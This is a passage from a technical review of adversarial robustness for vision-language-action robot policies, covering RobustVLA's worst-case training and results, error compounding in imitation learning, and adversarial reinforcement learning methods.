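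The distance also doesn't reflect when an error occurs. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a bottle. The gripper must line up precisely with the bottle's mouth to grasp it, but it can then carry the bottle high or low. The carrying takes up much of the recording and varies a lot, so it accounts for most of the average error. The researchers had an AI agent mark the short intervals in which accuracy decides the outcome, and measured the error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 versions of simulated policies, this improved the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the error over whole recordings had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so the policies with larger errors tended to do better.

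Physical contact makes the mismatch worse. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* that a robot's movements per time step are large in free space and shrink almost to zero during contact, when an error of less than a millimetre can jam a plug against the rim of its socket. A perturbation budget that allows the same change at every time step may therefore be trivial while the arm moves through free space but larger than the correct movement when the plug meets the socket.

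*Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching* (2026) defines a quantity closer to what an attack on a robot should maximise:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\left[\frac{d\big(Y(a),\,Y(a+\Delta)\big)}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the movement over a short interval, $\Delta$ is a small change to it, $Y$ is the eventual outcome of the task, and $d$ measures how much two outcomes differ. $S$ is large where a small change in movement greatly changes the outcome. Measuring $S$ requires rerunning the task with the changed movement, and recorded demonstrations contain no such reruns. Guo and colleagues trained only on recordings, so they used the flow-matching loss as a substitute.

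### The worst change to a demonstrated action

The ordinary flow-matching loss compares the predicted velocity $v_\theta$ with the correct one, $u = A^1 - A^0$, which leads from the noise to the demonstrated action chunk. With $o$ standing for the images and the instruction, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - u\rVert^2$$

Guo and colleagues add a change $\delta$ to the demonstrated chunk. No number in it may move by more than $\varepsilon = 0.03$, which is 1.5% of the range from −1 to 1. The change affects both the mixture and the correct velocity:

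$$\tau(A^1+\delta) + (1-\tau)A^0 = A^\tau + \tau\delta, \qquad (A^1+\delta) - A^0 = u + \delta$$

The worst-case loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau+\tau\delta,\, o) - u - \delta\rVert^2$$

The signs here follow the convention of *DRIFT* (2026), not that of Guo and colleagues, whose printed derivation has one sign wrong.

In the earlier example of a single number, the noise is −0.4, the demonstrated value is 0.6 and $\tau = 0.25$. Suppose the network predicts 1.1 and its prediction falls by 0.01 for each 0.01 rise in the mixture.

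| Change δ | Demonstrated value | Mixture | Correct velocity | Predicted velocity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.1500 | 1.00 | 1.1000 | 0.0100 |
| +0.03 | 0.63 | −0.1425 | 1.03 | 1.0925 | 0.0039 |
| −0.03 | 0.57 | −0.1575 | 0.97 | 1.1075 | 0.0189 |

The network overshoots, so the most harmful change moves the demonstrated value away from the overshoot and nearly doubles the loss. RobustVLA searches for this change with three PGD steps of 0.01 from a random start. A search that started at +0.01 would stop at −0.02, where the loss is 0.0156. The search would reach the worst value only if it started at zero or below.

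The training step then lowers the prediction. If the prediction dropped to 0.95, the worst change would become +0.03 and the next step would raise it again, so the original demonstration remains the point of balance. The full objective adds the worst-case loss to the ordinary loss with equal weight. Guo and colleagues call this a TRADES objective, but it shares only the two-part form with TRADES. The second term in TRADES compares two network outputs, while the second term here compares an output with an altered demonstration.

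Adversarial training of a classifier alters the image and keeps the label, whereas RobustVLA's action term alters the recorded movement and leaves the image unchanged. The policy therefore never learns what the scene looks like after the arm is pushed off course, or how to recover.

Guo and colleagues give three reasons the training should help anyway. The policy learns from noisy demonstrations as well as clean ones. The noise also works like label smoothing, a technique that makes a model less certain of any single answer. The loss also puts an extra penalty on outliers, the demonstrations that the policy fits badly.

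The algebra does not fit the last two explanations well. For a single number with error $e = v_\theta - u$, and ignoring the small effect of $\delta$ on the mixture, the worst case is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}(e-\delta)^2 = (|e|+\varepsilon)^2 = e^2 + 2\varepsilon|e| + \varepsilon^2$$

The middle term pulls the prediction towards the demonstration with the same force whatever the size of the error. It makes the total pull 10% stronger than that of the ordinary loss at an error of 0.3, but four times as strong at an error of 0.01. This relatively greater pull on small errors makes the policy more precise, which could explain a gain in robustness. For example, if a grasp tolerates an error of 0.05 and noise adds 0.02, the grasp fails when the policy's own error is 0.04 but succeeds when it is 0.02.

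Random changes to the demonstrations would not have this effect. If $\delta$ averages zero, the expected value of $(e-\delta)^2$ is $e^2$ plus a constant, which does not influence training. So in theory, searching for the worst change matters. Guo and colleagues did not compare against a policy trained with random action noise, so their experiments cannot confirm this.

### The same search with tokens

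OpenVLA outputs bin numbers, so its version of the loss is again cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues alter the demonstrated movement before it becomes a token and look for the change that raises the cross-entropy most. The altered value must fall in the original bin or an adjacent one.

A shift of 0.30 belongs to bin 166, so the only possible labels are 165, 166 and 167. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 5%, 60% and 25%. The losses are 3.0, 0.5 and 1.4, so the search changes the label to 165. Training on such labels raises the probability of the neighbouring bins, which partly makes up for the token loss ignoring the order of the bins. A value can move by at most two bin widths, or about 0.016, which is roughly half of π0's budget.

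### Disturbed inputs and the bandit rule

For images and instructions, Guo and colleagues keep the demonstrated movement as the correct answer and change what the policy receives. If $\omega$ is a disturbance such as a rotated image or a reworded instruction, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \omega(o)) - u\rVert^2$$

RobustVLA needed a way to choose which of many kinds of disturbance to use at each training step. Using each equally often would waste time on disturbances the policy already handles, while always using the one that seems worst could leave others untested for long periods.

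They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The payout of a disturbance is the amount by which it raises the flow-matching loss above the loss on the clean input. At step $n$ the algorithm chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

$$r_n(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N(\omega)}}$$

where $r_n(\omega)$ is the recent average payout on a standardised scale, $N(\omega)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen that disturbance, and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose that after 100 steps the algorithm has chosen dead pixels 50 times, with an average payout of 0.5, and image rotation 10 times, with an average payout of 0.2. The scores are 0.80 and 0.88, so rotation comes next even though it has done less harm so far. As the count for rotation grows, its bonus shrinks. (The printed pseudocode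 gives the bandit the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest disturbance. The text describes the opposite, so this appears to be a slip.)

The bandit picks only the kind of disturbance. RobustVLA then runs a PGD search on the pixels of the disturbed image, with the usual budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The search takes three steps of two levels each, so it can move a pixel by up to six levels. The input part of the method therefore combines bandit-selected augmentation with a short adversarial search.

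### Results in simulation

Guo and colleagues tested the policies on LIBERO. Five of the 17 disturbances add noise to the actions, and a sixth pushes the robot with a force of 200 newtons for a few time steps at irregular intervals. The other eleven affect the inputs: six distort the images, two change the lighting or add irrelevant objects, and three reword the instruction. Some input disturbances are severe, such as random image noise with a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels and a dead-pixel test that sets a tenth of the pixels to an extreme value.

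The RobustVLA paper reports the 17-disturbance averages in the table below. The averages for outputs and inputs are calculated from its results for the individual disturbances.

| Training of π0 | Clean success | Six output disturbances | Eleven input disturbances | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 43.2% | 73.2% | 62.6% |
| Randomly chosen input disturbances | 94.8% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 61.8% |
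| Action-noise term only | 96.0% | 50.5% | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| Input term only | 94.9% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 71.7% |
| Both terms, without the bandit | 94.9% | 50.9% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5% | 51.2% | 90.4% | 76.6% |

The full method raised average success under disturbance by 14 points and lowered success without disturbance by half a point. It improved on ordinary π0 under all 17 disturbances, with an average gain of 8.0 points for disturbances to the output and 17.2 points for disturbances to the input.

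The action-noise term alone reached only 64.8%, but that figure understates its effect on actions, because eleven of the 17 tests concern inputs. On the output disturbances, it accounts for 7.3 points of the full method's 8.0-point gain. Its best result was against a constant offset of 0.03 on every action, where success rose from 23.0% to 44.9%. This offset is much harder to handle than random noise of up to 0.04, under which ordinary π0 still succeeded in 63.5% of attempts. Random errors tend to cancel, so over 100 steps they typically add up to about 0.2, while the constant offset adds up to 3 unless the policy corrects for it. The offset is also the action disturbance most like an attack, since it always pushes in the same direction.

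The external force, by contrast, remained almost as harmful as before, with success rising only from 37.1% to 40.8% under the full method. One would expect this, since the training changes the recorded movements but never exposes the policy to a displaced arm. Doubling the training budget $\varepsilon$ to 0.06 did not help with action noise either. Average success under the five kinds of action noise stayed at 53%, and clean success dropped by 1.6 points.

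The improvement under input disturbances is large but uneven. Success rose from 51.4% to 93.8% under random image noise and from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels. These two disturbances account for nearly half of the total gain across all 17. Ordinary π0 already succeeded in more than 93% of attempts under motion blur, changed lighting or irrelevant objects, which left little room to improve. Training and testing also used the same set of disturbances, with exceptions such as the external force. The high scores on image noise are therefore mainly evidence that the policy learned to handle the kinds of noise it was trained on.

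Even so, familiarity with the disturbances does not fully explain the result, because training on randomly chosen ones left average success slightly below that of ordinary π0. The group suggests that this policy had adapted to a few easy disturbances, and it did much worse than before on reworded instructions. With both loss terms in place, adding the bandit rule raised average success from 69.3% to 76.6%. How training time is divided among the disturbances therefore seems to matter about as much as the worst-case action noise. The two loss terms together also raised success by more than the sum of their separate gains. Most of the extra gain came from the instruction tests, where neither term helped on its own. Guo and colleagues do not explain this pattern in detail.

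The token version gave similar results, raising OpenVLA's average success under the same disturbances from 34.4% to 47.6%. Random image noise and dead pixels again accounted for nearly half of the gain, and success under random image noise alone rose from 0.8% to 60.9%. Under the five kinds of action noise, success rose from about 18% to 25%.

RobustVLA's advantage over π0 grew as disturbances got stronger, but the robot did not always succeed often enough to be usable. π0 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts when the action noise was 2.5% of the range and in none at 5%. RobustVLA's advantage at 5% was 8.7 points, so it must still have failed in about nine out of ten attempts.

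### Results on a real robot

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 for a physical FR5 robot arm with two cameras. The four tasks were to pick up a blue bowl from a blue plate, pick up a bowl from a plate of varying colour, put bread on a plate, and place a cup next to a plate. Each task had 25 demonstrations. Every method succeeded in all attempts without disturbances.

The group then added a neon light and irrelevant objects, altered the motor calibration, and interfered with the communication between computer and arm. A speech recogniser transcribed instructions spoken in dialect or in an unusual word order, and software added the same image distortions as in simulation. Each method had ten trials per task for each of the four categories of disturbance, or 160 in total. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, or 105 more successes in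 160 trials, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

This is several times the gain in simulation. The group attributes it to the small number of demonstrations, and a further test on the bowl task supports them:

| Demonstrations | π0 under disturbance | RobustVLA under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More data made π0 more robust, but with 100 demonstrations it still did much worse than RobustVLA with 25. This is a considerable practical benefit for a laboratory that has to record every demonstration by hand. The analysis of real-robot failures, however, compared RobustVLA with ordinary π0 and BYOVLA, which edits distracting regions out of the camera image while the robot is running. Neither had trained on disturbed inputs, so the comparison cannot show how much of RobustVLA's advantage came from the worst-case search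 and how much came simply from training on similar disturbances.

### What the tests measure

RobustVLA trains with PGD on both actions and images, but none of the 17 tests uses PGD or any other attack optimised against the defended policy. Most use random noise, and some apply a fixed change, such as the constant offset. The "adversarial prompts" contain distracting words and typing errors not optimised against this policy. As the classifier trained on Gaussian noise showed, resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an optimised attack.

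RobustVLA may well do better than that classifier, since its training included a short pixel search, but these experiments don't show whether it would withstand 20 or 100 PGD steps at the budget it trained on. Attacks designed for flow-matching policies do exist. *DRIFT*, for example, describes an adversarial patch that diverts the path from noise to action in π0 and π0.5. The 76.6% measures reliability under noise and everyday disturbances, so it isn't comparable to a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack.

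The correlation of −0.95 between flow-matching loss and success may also rest on only four policies. Guo and colleagues compared the worst-case loss $L_{\text{out}}$ with success under action noise. As the loss fell from 0.0686 to 0.0240, success rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. Those two success rates match the lowest and highest averages in a comparison of ordinary π0 with three versions of RobustVLA that had different action budgets. If the correlation was calculated from those four policies, it only just passes the usual 5% significance test. The group had also trained the three RobustVLA versions to lower the same loss.

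The result supports the claim that policies with a lower worst-case loss cope better with action noise on average. It does not show whether the change with the highest loss is also the most harmful.

Other evidence suggests caution even about the claim for averages. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared offline scores with 930 trials of a pick-and-place task on a low-cost arm. One of the policies was SmolVLA, a small VLA that uses flow matching. During training, its flow-matching loss on unseen demonstrations rose to two to three times its initial value, while the error of the movements it produced stayed level or fell by up to 12%.

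Cowling's explanation is that, after long training, such a network pulls any noisy mixture firmly towards actions it has already learned. At a single value of $\tau$, this is often wrong for a new demonstration, but the complete path from noise to action can still end at a suitable movement. The inner maximisation in RobustVLA uses the loss at a single value of $\tau$, so it may find a change that raises the loss there but hardly affects the finished movement.

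Even the error of the finished movement had essentially no relation to success among SmolVLA policies trained on the same demonstrations. In 47% of SmolVLA's trials the arm never left its starting position, a failure that no demonstration contains. In the trials where the arm did move, the rank correlation between error and success across SmolVLA policies was −0.81. So distance from a demonstration is informative about how well a policy handles a task it has begun, but it misses some of the ways a robot fails. These results come from one task on one arm, with no attacker, so the exact figures may not carry over to π0 on LIBERO.

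The values of $\tau$ used in training also matter. π0 is trained mostly on noisy mixtures. Parés-Morlans and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with about six times as many draws from the range where the mixture is nearly clean. Its success rate at inserting a plug rose from 30% to 50%, with 40 attempts in each condition, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). If the effect is real, a loss that rarely covers nearly clean mixtures is a poor measure of the fine corrections that contact requires, and a worst-case search on that loss has the same limitation.

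### The cost of the inner search

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 in about 42 hours on a single workstation graphics card. With a ten-step PGD search on the images, each training step would need eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so training would take about eleven times as long: 462 hours, or a little over 19 days. The search only needs gradients for the pixels, so skipping the parameter gradients could remove roughly a third of the work in each search step and shorten the run to about 13 days.

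Guo and colleagues limited the computation by using three PGD steps for the actions and three for the images. If each PGD step took a full pass, a training step would still need about seven passes instead of one. They advise using as many PGD steps as the available compute allows, since a longer search comes closer to the true worst case.

Searching over actions can take much less compute than searching over images. The images and the instruction stay the same while $\delta$ changes, so the vision-language model has to process them only once. *π0* describes this kind of reuse for running the policy, where only the action expert runs repeatedly. The expert has about 9% of the parameters, so by that measure ten search steps over the actions would take slightly less compute than one ordinary training step, and adding them would lengthen the 42-hour run to about 80 hours. An image search can't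 reuse computation in this way because each new image has to pass through the whole model.

An attack on the finished movement would avoid relying on a single value of $\tau$, but π0 runs its action expert ten times to produce one movement. Ten search steps would need a hundred passes through the expert and, if the search is over pixels, another ten through the rest of the model. This much computation limits which defences people try. Watanabe and colleagues wanted to train on the worst lighting for each image, but they judged the exact search "computationally prohibitive for VLAs" and drew lighting changes at random instead. This is data augmentation, although they call their method adversarial training.

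## Small errors over long tasks, and training in simulation

RobustVLA trains on one recorded moment at a time. A robot has to get through hundreds of moments in a row, so even a policy that is very reliable at each one can fail at many tasks.

Suppose each movement a policy makes has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the steps are independent, and a single unacceptable movement ruins the task. The chance of completing $T$ steps is $0.999^T$, which is about 80% for a 220-step task and 59% for a 520-step task. Succeeding at 95% of 520-step tasks would take 99.99% reliability per step. Even the best image classifiers are much less reliable than this under attack. The record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, and a robot with that reliability per step would complete fewer than 5% of ten-step tasks.

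Real robots can recover from many mistakes, so the calculation overstates the risk of failure in that respect. But it also treats mistakes as independent, which understates the risk. A printed patch stays in view from frame to frame, and a wrong movement can take the robot to a position that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. Success on LIBERO's Long suite stayed low even after Xu and colleagues defended a policy against patches, perhaps partly because its tasks are long.

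### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a behaviour-cloned policy $\pi$ departs from the demonstrator $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps. Then

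$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, so the probability of ever making one is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other arises because, in the worst case, the policy never gets back to a familiar situation and loses every remaining step, up to $T$ in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 48 lost steps out of 220 and 270 out of 520. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected loss over 520 steps would be about half a step.

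The growth with $T^2$ can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a model that predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. If the model errs only once in 1,000 predictions when its input is correct, the paper's formula gives about 99 expected mistakes in 520 steps. The formula matches a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it.

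Adversarial training on recorded frames can lower $\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound. But the training doesn't change the second factor of $T$, which depends on what the policy does in situations missing from the recordings.

If the demonstrator could always repair a mistake quickly, the bound would be much smaller. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If $u$ is 5, the bound for 520 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is 2.6 lost steps instead of 270. However, $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, and ordinary behaviour cloning never measures that rate.

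### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower that error rate. It trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets the policy attempt the task. The demonstrator then labels each situation the policy encountered with the action it should have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the original data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations it encounters itself, provided that the type of model can fit the combined data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

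One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A linear controller set the steering five times a second from a small version of the game image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart never fell off.

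In *Super Mario Bros.*, the behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of how to get free. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but it then learned how to get free from the planner's corrections.

DAgger covers situations that the policy reaches through its own mistakes, but it does not search for a worst case, and an attacker may force the policy into quite different situations. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines whether an optimised patch drives a robot running a VLA policy into positions that are harder to recover from than those caused by ordinary errors. One control disturbs the robot's actions by the same amount as the patch does, and another also keeps the errors pointing in a consistent direction. The paper describes adversarial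 effects that persist after the patch is gone. It also applies DAgger's principle to attacks by training a small recovery module on the situations they produced.

The main drawback of DAgger is how much of the demonstrator's time it takes. A planning program can label thousands of game images, but a person has to work out what a robot arm should have done from each awkward position. Robotics groups still use the idea. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), for example, includes a stage that adds human corrections to a two-handed robot's training data.

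### Why continuous actions are harder

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound counts a step as correct only if the policy's action is the same as the demonstrator's. This makes sense for a game with four buttons, but a policy with continuous outputs almost never produces exactly the demonstrated number. It is therefore wrong at almost every step, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured error as distance from the demonstrated action. They proved that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that seem favourable.

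The demonstrator in their theorem is deterministic and reacts smoothly, so similar situations lead to similar actions. The physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. The learner sees only recorded demonstrations and does not know the physics. It must produce a policy that is smooth, looks only at the current state, and has either no randomness or the same amount of randomness everywhere. For any such learning method, there is a problem on which

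$$\text{error in operation} \;\ge\; C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is a constant. $\varepsilon_n$ is proportional to the error that a good learner can achieve in the demonstrator's own situations, given $n$ demonstrations. $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the policy's output may change. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps and 131 after 100. The second term in the braces stops this growth.

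A simplified version of the problem shows the cause. Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance from its intended path and $u_t$ its correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

where $\rho$ is 1.05 and $\xi$ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations do not reveal which, because the demonstrator never leaves the path. Suppose the robot starts 1 mm off. The correction $u = -1.05x$ removes the error at once if $\xi$ is +1, but if $\xi$ is −1 it multiplies the error by 2.1 at each step, and after ten steps the robot is 1.7 metres away. Making no correction is the safest fixed rule, and the error still grows to 13 cm after 100 steps.

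This simplified system is unstable when left alone. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. But the policy has to copy the demonstrator, and copying makes one of the two possible systems unstable.

Policies can avoid the theorem's result by violating its conditions. In the simplified problem, a policy that alternates between $-1.05x$ and $+1.05x$ removes the error within two steps for either value of $\xi$. A policy with memory can infer the sign of $\xi$ from the effect of its last correction. Randomness that depends on the situation also helps. A policy that chooses between the two corrections by coin toss at each step soon picks the right one, although the error can grow large in the rare runs where it repeatedly picks the wrong one.

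Action chunks are another way to limit the growth of small errors. A robot that carries out several predicted movements before it looks again does not react to its own small errors during the chunk, so a stable system has time to damp them. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on the difficult system from their proof. As training went on, ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse in operation, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions from noise much as flow matching does, performed better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. However, random actions beat every learned policy because the system was stable without any control. The experiment is therefore a good test of the theory but gives little indication of how large the effect is for a robot in a kitchen.

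Plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system may be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from demonstrations close to that path can avoid this growth in general, whatever kind of policy it produces. The proven growth factor is then $2^H$, and action chunking does not prevent it.

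π0 outputs chunks and generates them from random noise, so it falls outside the theorem's main conditions. OpenVLA's tokens make exact matches possible, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error from dividing movements into bins can itself compound. Neither policy is bound to fail on long tasks. The theorem does mean that a small error on demonstrations, or a small worst-case error on demonstrations, is not enough to guarantee success.

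Adversarial training is less obviously connected to this result. It usually makes a network's output change more gradually with its input, which gives the policy a better guarantee if the robot and policy together are stable. If they are not, the theorem covers this kind of gradual policy.

### An attacker who plans over a whole task

An attacker wants the task to fail and may not care about the error in any one frame. The matching defence would train the policy against the sequence of alterations that does most harm to the whole attempt:

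$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

The reward $r$ measures progress on the task, $s_t$ is the true state of the world, and $\nu(s_t)$ is the false version that the attacker gives the policy. $B(s_t)$ is the perturbation budget, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The attacker changes only the policy's observations, while the world continues from its true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this setup a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

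For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. The policy chooses its action from the false observation $\hat s$, but the consequences follow from the real state $s$. The minimum takes the place of the inner maximisation, and it includes the value of the next state. A search on the frame loss would prefer an alteration that moves the gripper 3 cm in empty space to one that moves it 2 mm during a grasp. This search would choose the 2 mm error if it ruined the task.

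Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. In a toy example with three states, the attacker makes each state look like another, so the policy that is best without an attacker always chooses the wrong action and gets no reward. A policy that acts at random gets some reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because making a policy do better under attack in one state makes it do worse in another.

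They also bound how much reward an attacker can take away. The loss is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change that an allowed alteration can cause in the policy's action probabilities, with

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if no alteration shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.5%. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 means looking roughly 100 steps ahead, and $\alpha$ grows with the square of the number of steps, much as the behaviour-cloning bound grows with $T^2$.

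The bound suggests a training method that penalizes the policy when an altered observation changes its action probabilities. The penalty resembles the second term in TRADES, but it applies to the states the agent visits during training. The method made agents considerably more robust across ten environments, from Atari games to simulated walking, and in several it also improved performance without an attacker. Simply training agents under attack had worked less well. That approach was often unstable, and an earlier attempt on Pong raised the score under attack only from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, with +21 being a perfect score.

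### Learning against an opponent

A trained opponent can replace the search for the worst sequence. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks in simulation. One controlled a walking, hopping or swimming robot. The other, the opponent, pushed on selected parts of the robot's body, such as the feet, and received the first network's reward with the sign reversed. The algorithm alternated between training the robot's network and training the opponent, keeping the other network fixed each time.

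The robots became better at handling changes in mass and friction. Over 50 training runs per task, they also averaged higher rewards than ordinarily trained robots on four of the five tasks when nothing disturbed them. Training against this kind of opponent might help with external pushes, where RobustVLA improved little.

The opponent's strength needs careful control. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable, and the robot learns nothing from an opponent that always wins. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the opponent learning faster than the robot. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), later researchers found convergence problems even in simple linear systems. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*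 (2021) applies the same alternating scheme to an opponent that alters what the agent sees, which is closer to an attack on a camera.

### Why recordings cannot replace a simulator

A demonstration records what happened after only one action in each situation. To measure the harm from an altered image, the trainer needs to know what would have happened after the action it causes. If the alteration sends the gripper 3 cm to the left, the next camera image shows the bowl from a new angle, which no demonstration recorded. The trainer can calculate the error in the current frame but not whether the robot would have recovered.

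Either a simulator or a real robot can supply the missing consequences, but training takes many attempts. One recent experiment with VLA policies used up to 300 rounds of 512 simulated attempts, or 153,600 attempts per trained policy. At 20 seconds each, one physical robot would need about 36 days without a break, not counting the time to reset objects or the attempts needed to train an opponent. Pinto and colleagues also considered training on real robots too dangerous. In a simulator, the opponent can change the friction of a surface in the middle of a task. But simulated physics and images differ from real ones, so a policy may become robust to the simulated version of an attack and not to the real one.

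### Altered images in reinforcement learning

The experiment with 153,600 attempts comes from *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026). The researchers altered images at random, so they tested augmentation rather than adversarial training, but their results still show how a VLA policy reacts when altered images enter closed-loop training.

They started with π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, another VLA policy with a flow-matching action head. Both had learned LIBERO's Spatial suite from demonstrations. The policies then practised the same tasks in simulation with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes successful actions more likely while limiting the size of each update. PPO uses two modules. The actor chooses the movements. The critic $V$ estimates how well the attempt will go from the current situation, and the difference between the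 outcome and the estimate tells the actor which movements to favour:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic's estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after a movement, $\delta_t$ is about +0.2 and PPO makes that movement more likely.

Grooten and Vanschoren showed the policies only clean images during practice. In the updates that followed, they blended each image equally with a random photograph for the actor, the critic or both. They then tested the policies on the original suite and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes textures, lighting, object layout, camera position and image noise. The LIBERO-Plus figures are averages over these five categories, which contain 1,662 tasks in total.

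| Module given altered images | π0.5, original | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | GR00T N1.5, original | GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 56.7% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| Neither | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |

Altering the actor's images ruined both policies, and most of these runs ended early, after 100 rounds. Altering only the critic's images did no harm and raised π0.5's average on LIBERO-Plus by 7.8 points. Most of that gain came from noisy images, where success rose from 40.7% to 67.8%, and changed camera positions, from 45.7% to 55.1%. Photographs did not help GR00T N1.5 on average, but shifting the critic's images by up to 10 pixels raised its score to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning without any altered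 images produced larger gains on LIBERO-Plus, 17 points for π0.5 and 39 for GR00T N1.5, although some of that must reflect greater general skill at the tasks.

Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the collapse occurs because the actor produces too many bad actions from altered images, so PPO's limit cuts off a large share of the updates. The limit applies to the ratio between an action's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the robot took it. This ratio normally starts near 1, but if the robot chose a movement from a clean image and the update evaluates that movement on a blended image, the ratio can be far from 1 before the policy has learned anything. Outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, PPO can discard the learning signal. In their measurements, the share of limited updates rose whenever the actor received altered images, which is consistent with this explanation.

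If the mismatch caused the collapse, the collapse is weak evidence about training against an attacker who is present while the robot practises. The actor would then choose its movements from the same altered images it learns from, so the ratio would start near 1 again. The experiment did not include this variant.

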